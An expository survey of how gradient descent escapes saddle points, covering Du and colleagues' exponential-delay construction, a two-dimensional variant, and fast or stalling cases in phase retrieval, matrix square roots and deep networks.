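Gradient descent from a natural random start usually escapes a single saddle in only a few steps. Escaping a sequence of saddles can take exponentially more, because the steps away from one saddle can bring gradient descent closer to the stable set of the next.

### One saddle

Gradient descent on f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² with step size η = ¼ halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5 at each step. If the iterate starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, it leaves once |x₂| exceeds 1, so it is still inside after T steps only if |x₂| was at most 1.5⁻ᵀ at the start. If x₂ starts uniformly on [−1, 1], the probability of this is 1.5⁻ᵀ, or about 0.0003 for T = 20. The mean escape time is the sum of these probabilities over T = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is three steps.

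The mean escape time is also short at other quadratic saddles. If the Hessian has an eigenvalue −β and the starting component along its eigenvector is uniform on [−r, r], that component grows to size r within 1 + 1/(ηβ) steps on average. This bound does not depend on the dimension, because the other components do not affect this one.

Du and colleagues describe two ways to make escape from a single saddle slow for almost every starting point. One is to draw the initial x₂ from a very thin band around the axis. If |x₂| starts at or below 1.5⁻ᵀ, the iterate stays in the square for at least T steps, so to guarantee a delay of 1,000 steps, the band can extend only about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ to either side of the axis.

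The other way to get a long delay is to start far from the saddle, on a long slope where f = −4x₁ + x₂². With η = ¼, each step on the slope moves the iterate one unit to the right and halves x₂. A run that starts near x₁ = −R reaches the saddle after about R steps, by which time x₂ has shrunk by a factor of about 2ᴿ. Near the saddle x₂ grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so it takes about (ln 2/ln 1.5)R ≈ 1.71R more steps to recover. Because the delay is only proportional to R, the start must be exponentially far away for the delay to be exponentially long. Du and colleagues consider both set-ups unnatural.

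### Exit times near a general saddle

Most functions are only approximately quadratic near a saddle, and the approximation error matters when the iterate starts close to the stable set. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, start gradient descent on the surface of a small ball of radius r around a strict saddle x* and bound the number of steps until the iterate leaves the ball.

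Their simpler argument treats the hardest case, a single negative eigenvalue, which is −β or lower. Let aₖ be the component of xₖ − x* along its eigenvector, with the sign chosen so that a₀ ≥ 0. If f is ρ-Hessian-Lipschitz, the gradient inside the ball differs from its linear approximation ∇²f(x*)(x − x*) by at most ½ρr². As long as aₖ is non-negative and the iterate is in the ball, one step gives

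aₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 + ηβ)aₖ − ½ηρr².

Suppose a₀ ≥ ρr²/β. The error term then cancels at most half of the growth, so a grows by a factor of at least 1 + ½ηβ per step, and the iterate reaches the edge of the ball within about

ln(β/(ρr))/ln(1 + ½ηβ)

steps. (Dixit and colleagues allow any fraction between 0 and 1 in place of the half.) For fixed β, ρ and η, the bound grows only like ln(1/r).

The condition on a₀ requires the component along the eigenvector to be at least a fraction ρr/β of the initial distance r. This fraction shrinks with r, so for small r most of the sphere satisfies the condition. In the running example, β = 1 and ρ = 6. With r = 0.01 and η = 0.1, gradient descent leaves the ball within about 58 steps if the initial |y| is at least 6% of the distance from the saddle.

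The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dixit and colleagues give an example in which the iterate leaves quickly even though the component does not grow at every step. To cover such trajectories, they assume that f is analytic near its saddles and that no Hessian eigenvalue at a critical point is close to zero. They then approximate the Hessian near the saddle to first order in the distance from it, which gives an approximate formula for the whole trajectory.

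For η = 1/ℓ, they prove that some of these approximate trajectories leave the ball in a number of steps of order ln(1/r). Their bound requires the negative curvature directions to account for more than a share

rρℓd/(δ(ℓ + β))

of the squared initial distance, where δ is the smallest gap between separate groups of Hessian eigenvalues at the saddle. Unlike the simpler condition, this one depends on the dimension. A share cannot exceed 1, so if the other constants stay fixed, r has to shrink at least as fast as 1/d for any start to qualify.

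Dixit and Bajwa continued this work in *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021). They bounded the relative error of the approximate trajectories by order r^(3/2) ln²(1/r), provided the exit takes at most order ln(1/r) steps. They also designed an algorithm that checks the starting condition near a saddle and, depending on the result, either continues gradient descent or takes one step of a higher-order method.

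All these bounds take as given the point where the iterate enters a saddle's neighbourhood. When gradient descent arrives from another saddle, that point depends on how long the previous escape took.

### Two saddles in a row

In the distant-start example, x₂ shrank during the R steps on the slope, and gradient descent then needed 1.71R more steps to undo the shrinkage. Time spent near an earlier saddle can have the same effect without a long slope. Du and colleagues illustrate this with three quadratic pieces, where L > γ > 0.

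| Region | f(x₁, x₂) | Critical point |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1 | −γx₁² + Lx₂² | saddle at (0, 0) |
| x₁ from 1 to 3, x₂ from 0 to 1 | L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂² | saddle at (2, 0) |
| x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 3 | L(x₁ − 2)² + L(x₂ − 2)² | minimum at (2, 2) |

Here L and γ are coefficients, so the Hessian eigenvalues are 2L and −2γ. The pieces do not match at their borders, but the full construction fixes this mismatch.

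Gradient descent starts in the first region and must leave it along x₁. Each step there multiplies x₁ by 1 + 2ηγ and x₂ by 1 − 2ηL. But the iterate must leave the second saddle along x₂. If the first escape takes t₁ steps, x₂ has shrunk to (1 − 2ηL)^t₁ times its starting value when the iterate enters the second region. x₂ then grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηγ per step.

Let t₂ be the step, counted from the start of the run, at which x₂ reaches 1. Then

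(1 + 2ηγ)^(t₂ − t₁) · (1 − 2ηL)^t₁ · x₂(0) ≥ 1.

Take logarithms and use x₂(0) ≤ 1, ln(1 + a) ≤ a and ln(1 − a) ≤ −a. This gives 2ηγ(t₂ − t₁) ≥ 2ηLt₁, and therefore

t₂ ≥ ((L + γ)/γ) · t₁.

The step size cancels, so a smaller η does not reduce the ratio. Escaping the second saddle alone takes at least L/γ times as long as escaping the first. If a third coordinate has been shrinking since the start, its recovery time depends on all of t₂, so the total time again grows by a factor of at least (L + γ)/γ.

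For L = e and γ = 1, this factor is 3.72. The actual growth is faster, because the inequalities for the logarithms are not tight. With η = 1/(4L), each step halves a shrinking coordinate, but a growing coordinate gains only 18% per step. Undoing one step of shrinkage takes about 4.1 steps of growth, so the total time is multiplied by about 5.1 at each saddle. If the first escape takes 10 steps, and we count only the steps needed to undo the shrinkage, the times are as follows.

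| Saddle | Steps from the start until escape | Size of the next coordinate relative to its start |
|---|---|---|
| first | 10 | 10⁻³ |
| second | 51 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| third | 261 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| fourth | 1,330 | about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. On most computers, rounding would therefore keep gradient descent at the fifth saddle permanently. In exact arithmetic it would escape after about 6,800 steps.

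### A smooth function with d saddles in a row

The full construction has one saddle for each coordinate. At stage i, the first i − 1 coordinates have already crossed and lie between 2τ and 6τ, where τ is a constant, and the others lie between 0 and τ. The function is

f(x) = Σⱼ﹤ᵢ L(xⱼ − 4τ)² − γxᵢ² + Σⱼ﹥ᵢ Lxⱼ² − (i − 1)ν,

where the constant ν makes the stages match in height. The saddle at this stage has its first i − 1 coordinates equal to 4τ and the rest equal to zero. Its Hessian has a single negative eigenvalue, −2γ, so the only way out is along xᵢ. While xᵢ grows, all the later coordinates shrink. After stage d, every coordinate lies between 2τ and 6τ, and f is a bowl with its minimum at (4τ, …, 4τ). Du and colleagues call the region that contains all the stages a tube.

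Between stages, xᵢ moves from τ to 2τ. In this range, a polynomial of the form

g₁(xᵢ) + g₂(xᵢ)xᵢ₊₁²

replaces the terms in xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁. The coefficient g₂ falls smoothly from L to −γ, so xᵢ₊₁ changes from a shrinking coordinate to a growing one as xᵢ crosses. The other part, g₁, slopes downwards at a rate of at least 2γτ, so the join contains no critical point and the iterate crosses it in at most about 1/(2ηγ) steps. The values and the first two derivatives of f agree at both ends of the join.

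The joins do not weaken the recursion. Let Sₖ be the step at which xₖ reaches τ. Up to that step, xₖ₊₁ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηL each time, and afterwards it grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2ηγ. The calculation for two saddles then gives Sₖ₊₁ ≥ ((L + γ)/γ)Sₖ. Du and colleagues set τ = e and start every coordinate at 1 or below, so the first coordinate has to grow at least e-fold, which takes at least 1/(2ηγ) steps. It follows that

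S_d ≥ (1/(2ηγ)) · ((L + γ)/γ)^(d−1).

The proof assumes η ≤ 1/(2L), which makes the first factor at least L/γ, which is greater than 1. Du and colleagues drop this factor and keep the power. With their values L = e and γ = 1, the power is about 1.4 × 10⁵ for d = 10 and 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 20. At a million steps per second, gradient descent would take at least 19 hours in 20 dimensions and about 1,100 years in 30.

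So far the function covers only starting points with no negative coordinates, and its saddles lie on the boundary of the tube. Du and colleagues fix both problems by reflecting the tube in every coordinate. The reflected pieces join smoothly because f depends on xⱼ only through xⱼ² near xⱼ = 0. The resulting 2ᵈ copies of the tube, which they call an octopus, together contain the whole cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. The function now has 2ᵈ minima, at the points (±4τ, …, ±4τ), and 2ᵈ − 1 saddles. A single run passes d of these saddles.

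The last step extends f from the octopus to all of d-dimensional space. Whitney proved in 1934 that such extensions exist for suitable smooth functions on closed sets, and Du and colleagues use a recent version by Alan Chang in which the bounds on the derivatives grow only polynomially with d. The extension may create new critical points outside the octopus, but they do not affect the argument because gradient descent started in the cube never leaves the octopus.

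A referee for the 2017 conference where Du and colleagues presented the work found many miscalculations, especially in the lemma about the joins, but did not think they threatened the proof. The referee also considered the statement of the extension theorem oversimplified. In a later version, Du and colleagues thank two readers for pointing out calculation errors.

### The theorem and its corollaries

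Suppose x₀ is uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. Du and colleagues proved that there is a function f on d-dimensional space for which |f| has a bound B, the constants B, ℓ and ρ are at most polynomial in d, and two statements hold:

- With probability one, gradient descent with step size η ≤ 1/ℓ stays at least a constant distance away from every local minimum for e^Ω(d) steps, meaning at least e^(cd) steps for some constant c > 0.
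- For every ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ, perturbed gradient descent comes within ε of a local minimum in a number of steps that is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

Perturbed gradient descent occasionally adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small. This restores the shrunken coordinates to a reasonable size, so every saddle takes about the same time to escape.

The first statement holds with probability one because the lower bound on S_d applies to every starting point in the cube. A better starting point can shorten the first escape only to about 1/(2ηγ) steps, and the later delays multiply that number. Until the last coordinate crosses, it is at least 2τ away from its value at any minimum, which gives the constant distance in the theorem.

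The theorem is compatible with the dimension-free bound for ε-stationary points because those points can lie near saddles. By the first corollary, for the same random start and some ε = 1/poly(d), gradient descent with η ≤ 1/ℓ almost surely does not visit any ε-second-order stationary point (an approximate local minimum) within e^Ω(d) steps.

Before the last coordinate has crossed, every point that gradient descent visits on the octopus is in either a quadratic stage or a join. In a quadratic stage, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −2γ, so the point fails the curvature test when ε < 4γ²/ρ. In a join, the gradient norm is at least γτ, so the point fails the gradient test when ε < γτ. Since ρ is at most polynomial in d, an ε of one over a polynomial in d is small enough for both.

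The second corollary extends the theorem to any starting distribution that places probability at least 1 − δ on a cube with centre z and half-width R. For each such distribution, some function satisfies the theorem's conclusion with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof shifts and stretches the original function f to f((x − z)/R). Gradient descent on the new function with step size η follows the same path, up to this shift and scaling, as gradient descent on f with step size η/R².

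Stretching divides ℓ by R² and ρ by R³, so the new constants remain polynomial in d unless R is extremely small. The corollary applies to the usual Gaussian initialization with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, because a cube of half-width σ log d contains almost all of the probability.

Du and colleagues compared plain and perturbed gradient descent in simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions. They used γ = 1, L = 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and η = 1/(4L). In the plots of f against the number of steps, each saddle appears as a flat stretch. For plain gradient descent, each stretch is longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, which increases with L/γ. For perturbed gradient descent, the stretches all have about the same length, of order 1/(ηγ) steps.

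Perturbed gradient descent was faster in every case. The plots cover about 1,000 steps in 5 dimensions and up to about 2,000 in 10, so they show only the beginning of the delay in the slowest cases. For L = 3, the formula for S_d gives at least 1,536 steps in 5 dimensions and about 1.6 million in 10.

The lack of randomness after the start hinders other methods too, though the known delay at a single saddle is much shorter. *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (2026) proves that for any deterministic second-order method there is a function on which the method needs about d/2 queries to get below the value at one saddle.

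### Exponential delay in two dimensions

In the construction of Du and colleagues, every saddle uses a new coordinate, so the number of saddles on the path equals the dimension. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, avoids this by using the same two coordinates in turn. The function is a staircase of n square blocks in the plane, each of width τ, with joins between them. In the odd-numbered blocks,

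f(x₁, x₂) = −γ(x₁ − s₁)² + L(x₂ − s₂)²,

up to a constant, where (s₁, s₂) is the centre of the block. The iterate leaves such a block to the right. In the even-numbered blocks, the two coordinates swap roles and the iterate leaves upwards. The last block contains the minimum.

While x₁ moves away from the centre of an odd block, x₂ approaches the horizontal centre line. The next block has the same centre line, and the iterate has to move away from it to escape. If t steps in one block multiply x₂'s distance from the line by (1 − 2ηL)ᵗ, the next escape takes at least about (L/γ)t steps.

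The factor is L/γ, compared with (L + γ)/γ for Du and colleagues, because a coordinate leaving one block enters the next far from the new centre line. Only the shrinkage in the preceding block then matters, whereas in the d-dimensional construction each coordinate shrinks from the start of the run. Over n blocks, gradient descent takes at least on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ steps.

The theorem requires L ≥ 2γ and η = 1/(4L). The starting point must lie in the first block, with x₁ within τ/(2e²) of the block's centre line, a strip that covers about 14% of the block. Zuo bounds the time spent in each join by 4L/γ steps, and the condition L ≥ 2γ makes the first escape long enough for the delay to keep growing despite that time.

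A further modification limits the result. In an odd block, an iterate left of the centre would normally move further left, away from the staircase. Zuo therefore replaces −γ(x₁ − s₁)² on that side by 4L(x₁ − s₁)², and makes the corresponding change in the even blocks. With η = 1/(4L), one step from the left side lands at the mirror image on the right, and the iterate continues in the intended direction.

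The second derivative along x₁ now jumps from 8L to −2γ at the centre line, so the function has no Hessian there and its saddles are not strict saddles in the usual sense. The smoothness constant ℓ is at least 8L, so the step size 1/(4L) is at least 2/ℓ, twice the upper limit in the theorem of Du and colleagues. With η ≤ 1/ℓ, an iterate on the left would approach the centre line without crossing it and would converge to the saddle. This construction therefore does not establish an exponential delay for the smooth functions and step sizes that Du and colleagues consider. Zuo acknowledges the missing second derivatives and leaves a version with a Lipschitz Hessian to future work. The report's later title, *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, is more cautious.

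Zuo also simulated the function with nine saddles, for L = 1 and L = 1.5. The time at each saddle grew by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts, until rounding error stopped gradient descent at one of them. Each step halves the distance from the centre line, and double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, so after about 50 steps the computer can no longer distinguish the coordinate from the centre line. This happens much later in the construction of Du and colleagues, where the coordinates shrink toward zero, because floating-point numbers can represent very small values. When Zuo added independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to every coordinate at each step, the method reached the global minimum.

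### How far the result reaches

Du and colleagues proved that no polynomial bound for plain gradient descent holds for every smooth function, but their theorem does not establish how common exponential delays are. A second referee called their example very special, because the path must pass through d adjoining saddle regions in the right order. Du and colleagues note that gradient descent may still be fast on functions with special structure, as it is for some problems in practice.

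The delay occurs without extreme steepness or curvature. Inside the octopus, the Hessian splits into blocks of at most two coordinates, with entries that depend only on L, γ and τ, so the smoothness constants there do not grow with d. The polynomial growth in the theorem comes from extending the function to the rest of space, which gradient descent never visits. The range of f inside the octopus grows only in proportion to d.

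A more serious limitation is that the minima lie far outside the starting cube. The cube reaches from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, but every coordinate of a minimum is 4e ≈ 10.9 in absolute value. Du and colleagues argue that this is common in unconstrained problems, because in high dimensions a random start usually lies in a thin shell and the algorithm often ends at a point outside it.

A third referee objected that the proof fixes the starting distribution before choosing the function. Someone who saw poor results could try a wider distribution, such as a cube ten times as wide as the distance to the minima. The second corollary provides a slow function for any given cube, but it does not settle this case because it stretches the function along with the cube, so the minima again lie outside the cube.

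The original function does not settle the question either, because the octopus fills only about 1.7 × (2/3)ᵈ of the volume of an enclosing box of half-width 6τ, or 0.05% for d = 20. Almost every start in this box would therefore fall outside the octopus, where the extension theorem determines f and the proof does not describe how gradient descent behaves.

Du and colleagues list the case of minima inside the starting region as an open problem. They expect a similar path past d saddles to still cause an exponential delay, but apparently no one has published a proof since.

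## Problems where plain gradient descent is fast and where it stalls

Gradient descent is slow on Du and colleagues' function because the coordinates along which it must escape later saddles shrink while it is still near earlier ones. The objection that this function is contrived has some support, since gradient descent is provably fast in phase retrieval and in computing matrix square roots, where the components that lead away from the saddles grow almost from the start. But deep networks with small weights can stall for a different reason: their saddles are so flat that second derivatives don't identify a direction of escape.

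### Phase retrieval

Let v be an unknown unit vector with n entries, and suppose we know only the squared measurements yᵢ = (aᵢᵀv)² for m known vectors aᵢ. The least-squares objective is

f(x) = (1/4m) Σᵢ ((aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)².

*Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2018) analyses plain gradient descent on f with a small constant step size. It assumes Gaussian measurement vectors, a Gaussian start with variance 1/n in each entry, and m at least n times a power of log m. With probability approaching one as n grows, gradient descent gets close to v or −v in about log n steps. The error then shrinks geometrically, so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of log n + log(1/ε) steps in total.

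The reason is easiest to see with infinitely many measurements. Let s be the size of the component of x along v, let q be the length of the rest of x, and let N = s² + q². One step then gives

s′ = (1 + 3η(1 − N))s and q′ = (1 + η(1 − 3N))q.

The minimum is at s = 1, q = 0, and the origin is a local maximum. The saddles have s = 0 and q = 1/√3, so they form a sphere perpendicular to v. Gradient descent converges to them only from starting points with s = 0, whereas a random start has s of about 1/√n.

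At the start N is close to 1, so s hardly changes while q falls towards 1/√3 within a few steps. N is then about 1/3, and s grows by a factor of 1 + 2η per step. At this rate, with η = 0.1, a signal component of 1/√1000 would reach 1 in about 19 steps. With a million unknowns, the component would start near 1/1000 and take about 38 steps.

The two growth factors differ by exactly 2η wherever the iterate is, so for small η the ratio s/q grows by a factor of at least 1 + 2η/(1 + η) at every step. No earlier saddle can shrink s relative to q, and since all the saddles lie on one sphere, the iterate has to move away from them only once.

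With finitely many measurements, the gradient differs from this ideal one by a random error, which must stay well below s even when s is only 1/√n. Bounding the error would be routine if each iterate were independent of the measurements, but every iterate depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues compare the actual run with hypothetical runs that each leave out one measurement. These runs stay very close to the actual one, so its iterates depend only weakly on any single measurement, and the error stays small.

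In their simulations with n between 100 and 1,000, m = 10n and η = 0.1, the error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps, and gradient descent reached five-digit accuracy within about 200. General bounds for methods designed to escape saddles are much larger, at about n³ steps for one such method. These bounds use smoothness constants for the whole space, which are of order n here, while the iterates stay in a region where f is much smoother.

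Gradient descent can behave differently when the measurements are not Gaussian. *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent* (Han, 2025) proved that the trajectory is the same for measurement vectors with other independent entries, provided that their third moment is zero and m exceeds n² by a factor of a power of log n. With m = 3,000, as in the paper's simulations, this guarantee would cover n up to about 55. At n = 50, random ±1 entries gave the same behavior as Gaussian ones, but exponentially distributed entries, whose third moment is not zero, did not. At n = 100 and 150, neither matched the Gaussian case. Han conjectures that the third-moment condition is necessary and that the speed of gradient descent depends on the distribution when m is much smaller than n².

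The squaring in the measurements also causes the initial plateau. Han shows that if the measurements are instead φ(aᵢᵀv) plus noise, where φ is a smooth function whose slope is never zero, the error shrinks geometrically from the first step until it reaches a level determined by the sample size.

### Matrix square roots

In *Global Convergence of Non-Convex Gradient Descent for Computing Matrix Squareroot*, Jain, Jin and colleagues (2015) compute the square root of a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues by minimising f(U) = ‖M − U²‖² over symmetric matrices U with no negative eigenvalues. They show that every critical point in this set other than the square root itself has a zero eigenvalue, so an algorithm can avoid all the saddles by keeping the smallest eigenvalue of U away from zero.

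Gradient descent does this without any modification. If U and M have the same eigenvectors, each eigenvalue u of U evolves separately, and with step size η it becomes

u′ = (1 − 2η(u² − μ))u,

where μ is the matching eigenvalue of M. When u is small, it grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ημ. For M = diag(4, 2) and U = diag(x, y), the saddles are at (2, 0) and (0, √2). Near the origin x grows by about 8η per step and y by about 4η, so y is already growing while x approaches 2.

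In general U and M have different eigenvectors. Jain and colleagues proved that, for a small enough step size, the smallest eigenvalue of U still never falls below the smaller of its starting value and √μ_min/10, where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of M. If this bound is b, then ‖∇f‖² ≥ 4b²f at every iterate, so the gradient can be small only where f is close to zero. By the descent lemma, f then falls by at least a fixed fraction per step.

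Starting from U₀ = √μ_max·I, gradient descent takes on the order of κ^(3/2) log(1/ε) steps, where μ_max and μ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M and κ = μ_max/μ_min is its condition number. Some dependence on κ is unavoidable with a fixed step size, because Jain and colleagues also found matrices on which gradient descent then needs at least κ steps from an unfavourable start. Their upper bound grows as 1/σ³ as the smallest eigenvalue σ of U₀ approaches zero, so the start must not be too close to the saddles.

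*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* works out what happens from a start near zero for the two-weight function

(w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)²,

which is the square-root objective for M = diag(4, 1) restricted to diagonal matrices. As this 2025 paper shows, gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, passes close to the saddle at (2, 0) when both weights start at a small size δ. The first weight grows like e^(16t) and the second like e^(4t), so they reach order one at times of about ln(1/δ)/16 and ln(1/δ)/4. For δ = 10⁻⁶, these are 0.9 and 3.5 time units. Adding more weights of this kind would not compound the delay, because each grows at its own rate from the beginning.

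### Products of many weights

The evidence against the objection comes from a function with only one target and no data. A linear network with one unit per layer multiplies its input by the product of its weights. Fitting that product to 1 means minimising

f(w) = ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_k)².

Suppose that all k weights start at the same small value α > 0. They stay equal under gradient flow, and their common value w satisfies

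dw/dt = (1 − wᵏ)wᵏ⁻¹ ≈ wᵏ⁻¹ while w is small.

For k = 2 the solution is w = αeᵗ, which reaches order one at time ln(1/α). For k > 2, dividing by wᵏ⁻¹ and integrating gives

w^(−(k−2)) = α^(−(k−2)) − (k − 2)t.

The right-hand side reaches zero at t = α^(−(k−2))/(k − 2), which is approximately the escape time.

| Weights k | Escape time | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/α) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
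| 3 | 1/α | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 1/(4α⁴) | 2,500 | 25 million |

Gradient descent with step size η takes about 1/η steps per unit of time, so at η = 0.1 the 2,500 units become 25,000 steps. With k = 6, the weights spend 94% of that time doubling from their starting value of 0.1 to 0.2.

The Hessian at the origin explains the jump between k = 2 and k = 3. For k = 2, f is Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's two-weight function ½(1 − xy)², which has a strict saddle at the origin, so the weights grow exponentially. For k ≥ 3, every second derivative of the product vanishes at the origin, and the Hessian is zero. The saddle is then non-strict, and the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not apply. The same distinction holds for linear networks with weight matrices. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, notes that networks with one hidden layer have only strict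 saddles, while deeper ones also have non-strict saddles, including the origin.

For the scalar product, another argument shows that gradient flow from a random start still does not converge to a non-strict saddle. If p is the product of the weights, every wᵢ² changes at the same rate, 2p(1 − p), so the differences wᵢ² − wⱼ² stay constant. At a non-strict saddle of f, at least three weights are zero. Three weights can all tend to zero only if their absolute values were equal at the start, and the set of such starts has zero volume. This argument depends on the form of f and fails for other non-strict saddles, such as that of x³.

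### Time exponential in depth

For a fixed α below 1, the escape time in the table grows exponentially with k. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that standard random starts can cause the same problem. The theorem covers objectives such as (w₁w₂⋯w_k + 1)², which is minimised when the product of the weights is −1. One such start is Xavier initialisation, which here draws each weight independently with mean zero and variance one. With probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(k)), gradient descent then needs e^(Ω(k)) steps to get within a constant of the minimum value. This holds even if the step size grows exponentially with k, up to a certain rate.

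The partial derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others. A standard Gaussian weight has a mean absolute value of 0.8, so the product of 49 of them has a mean absolute value of about 0.00002. The proof mainly shows that the gradient stays exponentially small throughout a region around the starting point, because otherwise a few steps might reach a region where the gradient is larger.

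Shamir proved a similar bound for weights that start close to 1, as in a residual network, with a step size below some constant. The product of the k weights starts positive and has to become negative, so all the weights decrease together. When they lie between 2/3 and 3/4, their product is at most (3/4)ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 50, and progress almost stops until one weight crosses zero. Exactly equal weights would approach the origin without ever crossing it, so this initialisation, unlike a random start in phase retrieval, is close to the stable set of a saddle.

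The bound is nearly tight. Shamir showed that, for the squared loss with a negative target and a small enough step size, gradient descent converges under mild conditions on the starting point, in a number of steps exponential in k up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Real layers have many units, and a matrix can change from one value to another without passing through zero. To test whether this removes the delay, Shamir trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices towards −I, with 50 runs of up to a billion steps at each depth. The number of steps grew exponentially with depth for Xavier initialisation and for matrices near the identity whose entries had random deviations of variance 1/(25k)², but not when that variance was 1/(25k). Experiments with other objectives suggested that exponential delays were not particularly common. A polynomial bound for deep linear networks would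 therefore have to depend on details of the initialisation or the target.

### Plateaus in networks with small weights

The initial scale of the weights largely determines whether gradient descent on a nonlinear network passes near such saddles. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) distinguishes several regimes. In the kernel regime, the weights of a very wide network stay so close to their starting values that the loss is approximately convex along the path, and gradient descent converges without needing to escape saddles. With much smaller starting weights, training begins near the saddle at the origin and may then pass near others. The loss stays flat near each saddle and drops sharply between them, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

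Near the origin, the loss of a ReLU network with L layers is approximately a constant plus a term that is homogeneous of degree L in the weights, so doubling every weight multiplies that term by 2ᴸ. Because the loss has kinks at the origin, it has no useful Hessian there, and Bantzis and colleagues study escape directions, along which gradient flow moves straight outwards. For L = 2, the norm of the weights grows exponentially. For larger L, the escape time scales as the starting norm to the power −(L − 2), as in the scalar example. In the fastest direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4), so deep layers at first pass on little more than a single feature. They conjecture that later saddles allow progressively more features, but they prove results only for the first escape.

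Depth alone does not determine how long the first plateau lasts. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, and start only the first r layers at a small scale α. Let Γ be the length of the vector E[yx], which measures the linear correlation between the inputs x and the target y. The escape time under gradient flow is of order

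- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/α)/Γ for r = 2,
- α^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3.

A deep network with two small layers thus has the same logarithmic delay as the product of two weights, and the total depth changes only the constant factors. The proof extends the conservation law for wᵢ² − wⱼ² to whole layers. With smooth activations, the differences between the layers' squared norms are no longer constant, but they change little while the signals inside the network are small. Rawal and DeWeese report close agreement with their experiments.

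The theory requires Γ > 0. If the target combines several features, their contributions to Γ can partly cancel, which lengthens the plateau. For a network with a single output, all the features begin to grow together, at relative strengths fixed by the data, so the first escape does not produce a staircase with one step per feature.

Several simpler models do have such staircases, or plateaus that begin later in training:

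- In diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient of a linear model is built from products of separate weights, *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds waiting times proportional to ln(1/α), with a different constant for each path through the network. Once a path becomes active, it settles in a time that does not depend on α.
- In narrow networks, hidden units can remain interchangeable for a long time. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes how such a plateau ends when small initial differences between the units grow exponentially.
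- *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) follows a very small network trained on 100 samples for two million steps. Training stalls near a degenerate region, moves slowly through nearly optimal weights, and finally reaches a solution that overfits.
- *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) finds saddle-to-saddle dynamics in multi-head attention on an artificial task in which some earlier positions matter more than others.

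These delays are logarithmic or polynomial in the starting scale, and none of these results shows waiting times multiplying repeatedly, as they do in the construction of Du and colleagues. The theory of later plateaus is incomplete. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), saddle-to-saddle dynamics have been proved for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, but following a deeper network through all of training remains an open problem.

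### Using higher derivatives

If second derivatives do not show the way out of a saddle, an algorithm could use third derivatives. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, call a critical point x a p-th order local minimum if, for some constant C and all y near x,

f(y) ≥ f(x) − C‖y − x‖ᵖ⁺¹.

The origin is a second-order local minimum of y³ − 3x²y because the Hessian is zero there, but it is not a third-order one because the function falls at a cubic rate in some directions. The origin is a third-order local minimum of x²y + y², but not a fourth-order one, since the function equals −¼x⁴ along the curve y = −½x².

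To be a third-order local minimum, a second-order stationary point must also have a zero third derivative along every direction in which the Hessian gives zero curvature. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time. The method of Anandkumar and Ge alternates a step based on the gradient and Hessian with one based on third derivatives. In the third-derivative step, it looks for a subspace in which the curvature is small compared with the third derivatives. It then draws random directions in that subspace until the third derivative along one of them is large enough, and moves in that direction. This takes at most two draws on average.

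If the iterates stay in a bounded region, every limit point of the method is a third-order local minimum, but the method takes a lot of computation. A function of d variables has d³ third derivatives, or 10¹⁸ for a network with a million weights. The guaranteed progress along a random direction also shrinks as the dimension grows. The upper bound on the number of iterations needed to bring the measure of remaining third-order descent below c is proportional to c^(−4.5), times a polynomial in d and the other constants.

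Even this method would not solve the problem for deep products. At the origin of ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃w₄)², all first, second and third derivatives are zero, so the method does not move. Using fourth derivatives does not give an efficient general method either, because Anandkumar and Ge proved that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard. This is true even if the function has a global minimum in the unit ball, has bounded derivatives up to order five there, and increases along every ray outside it.

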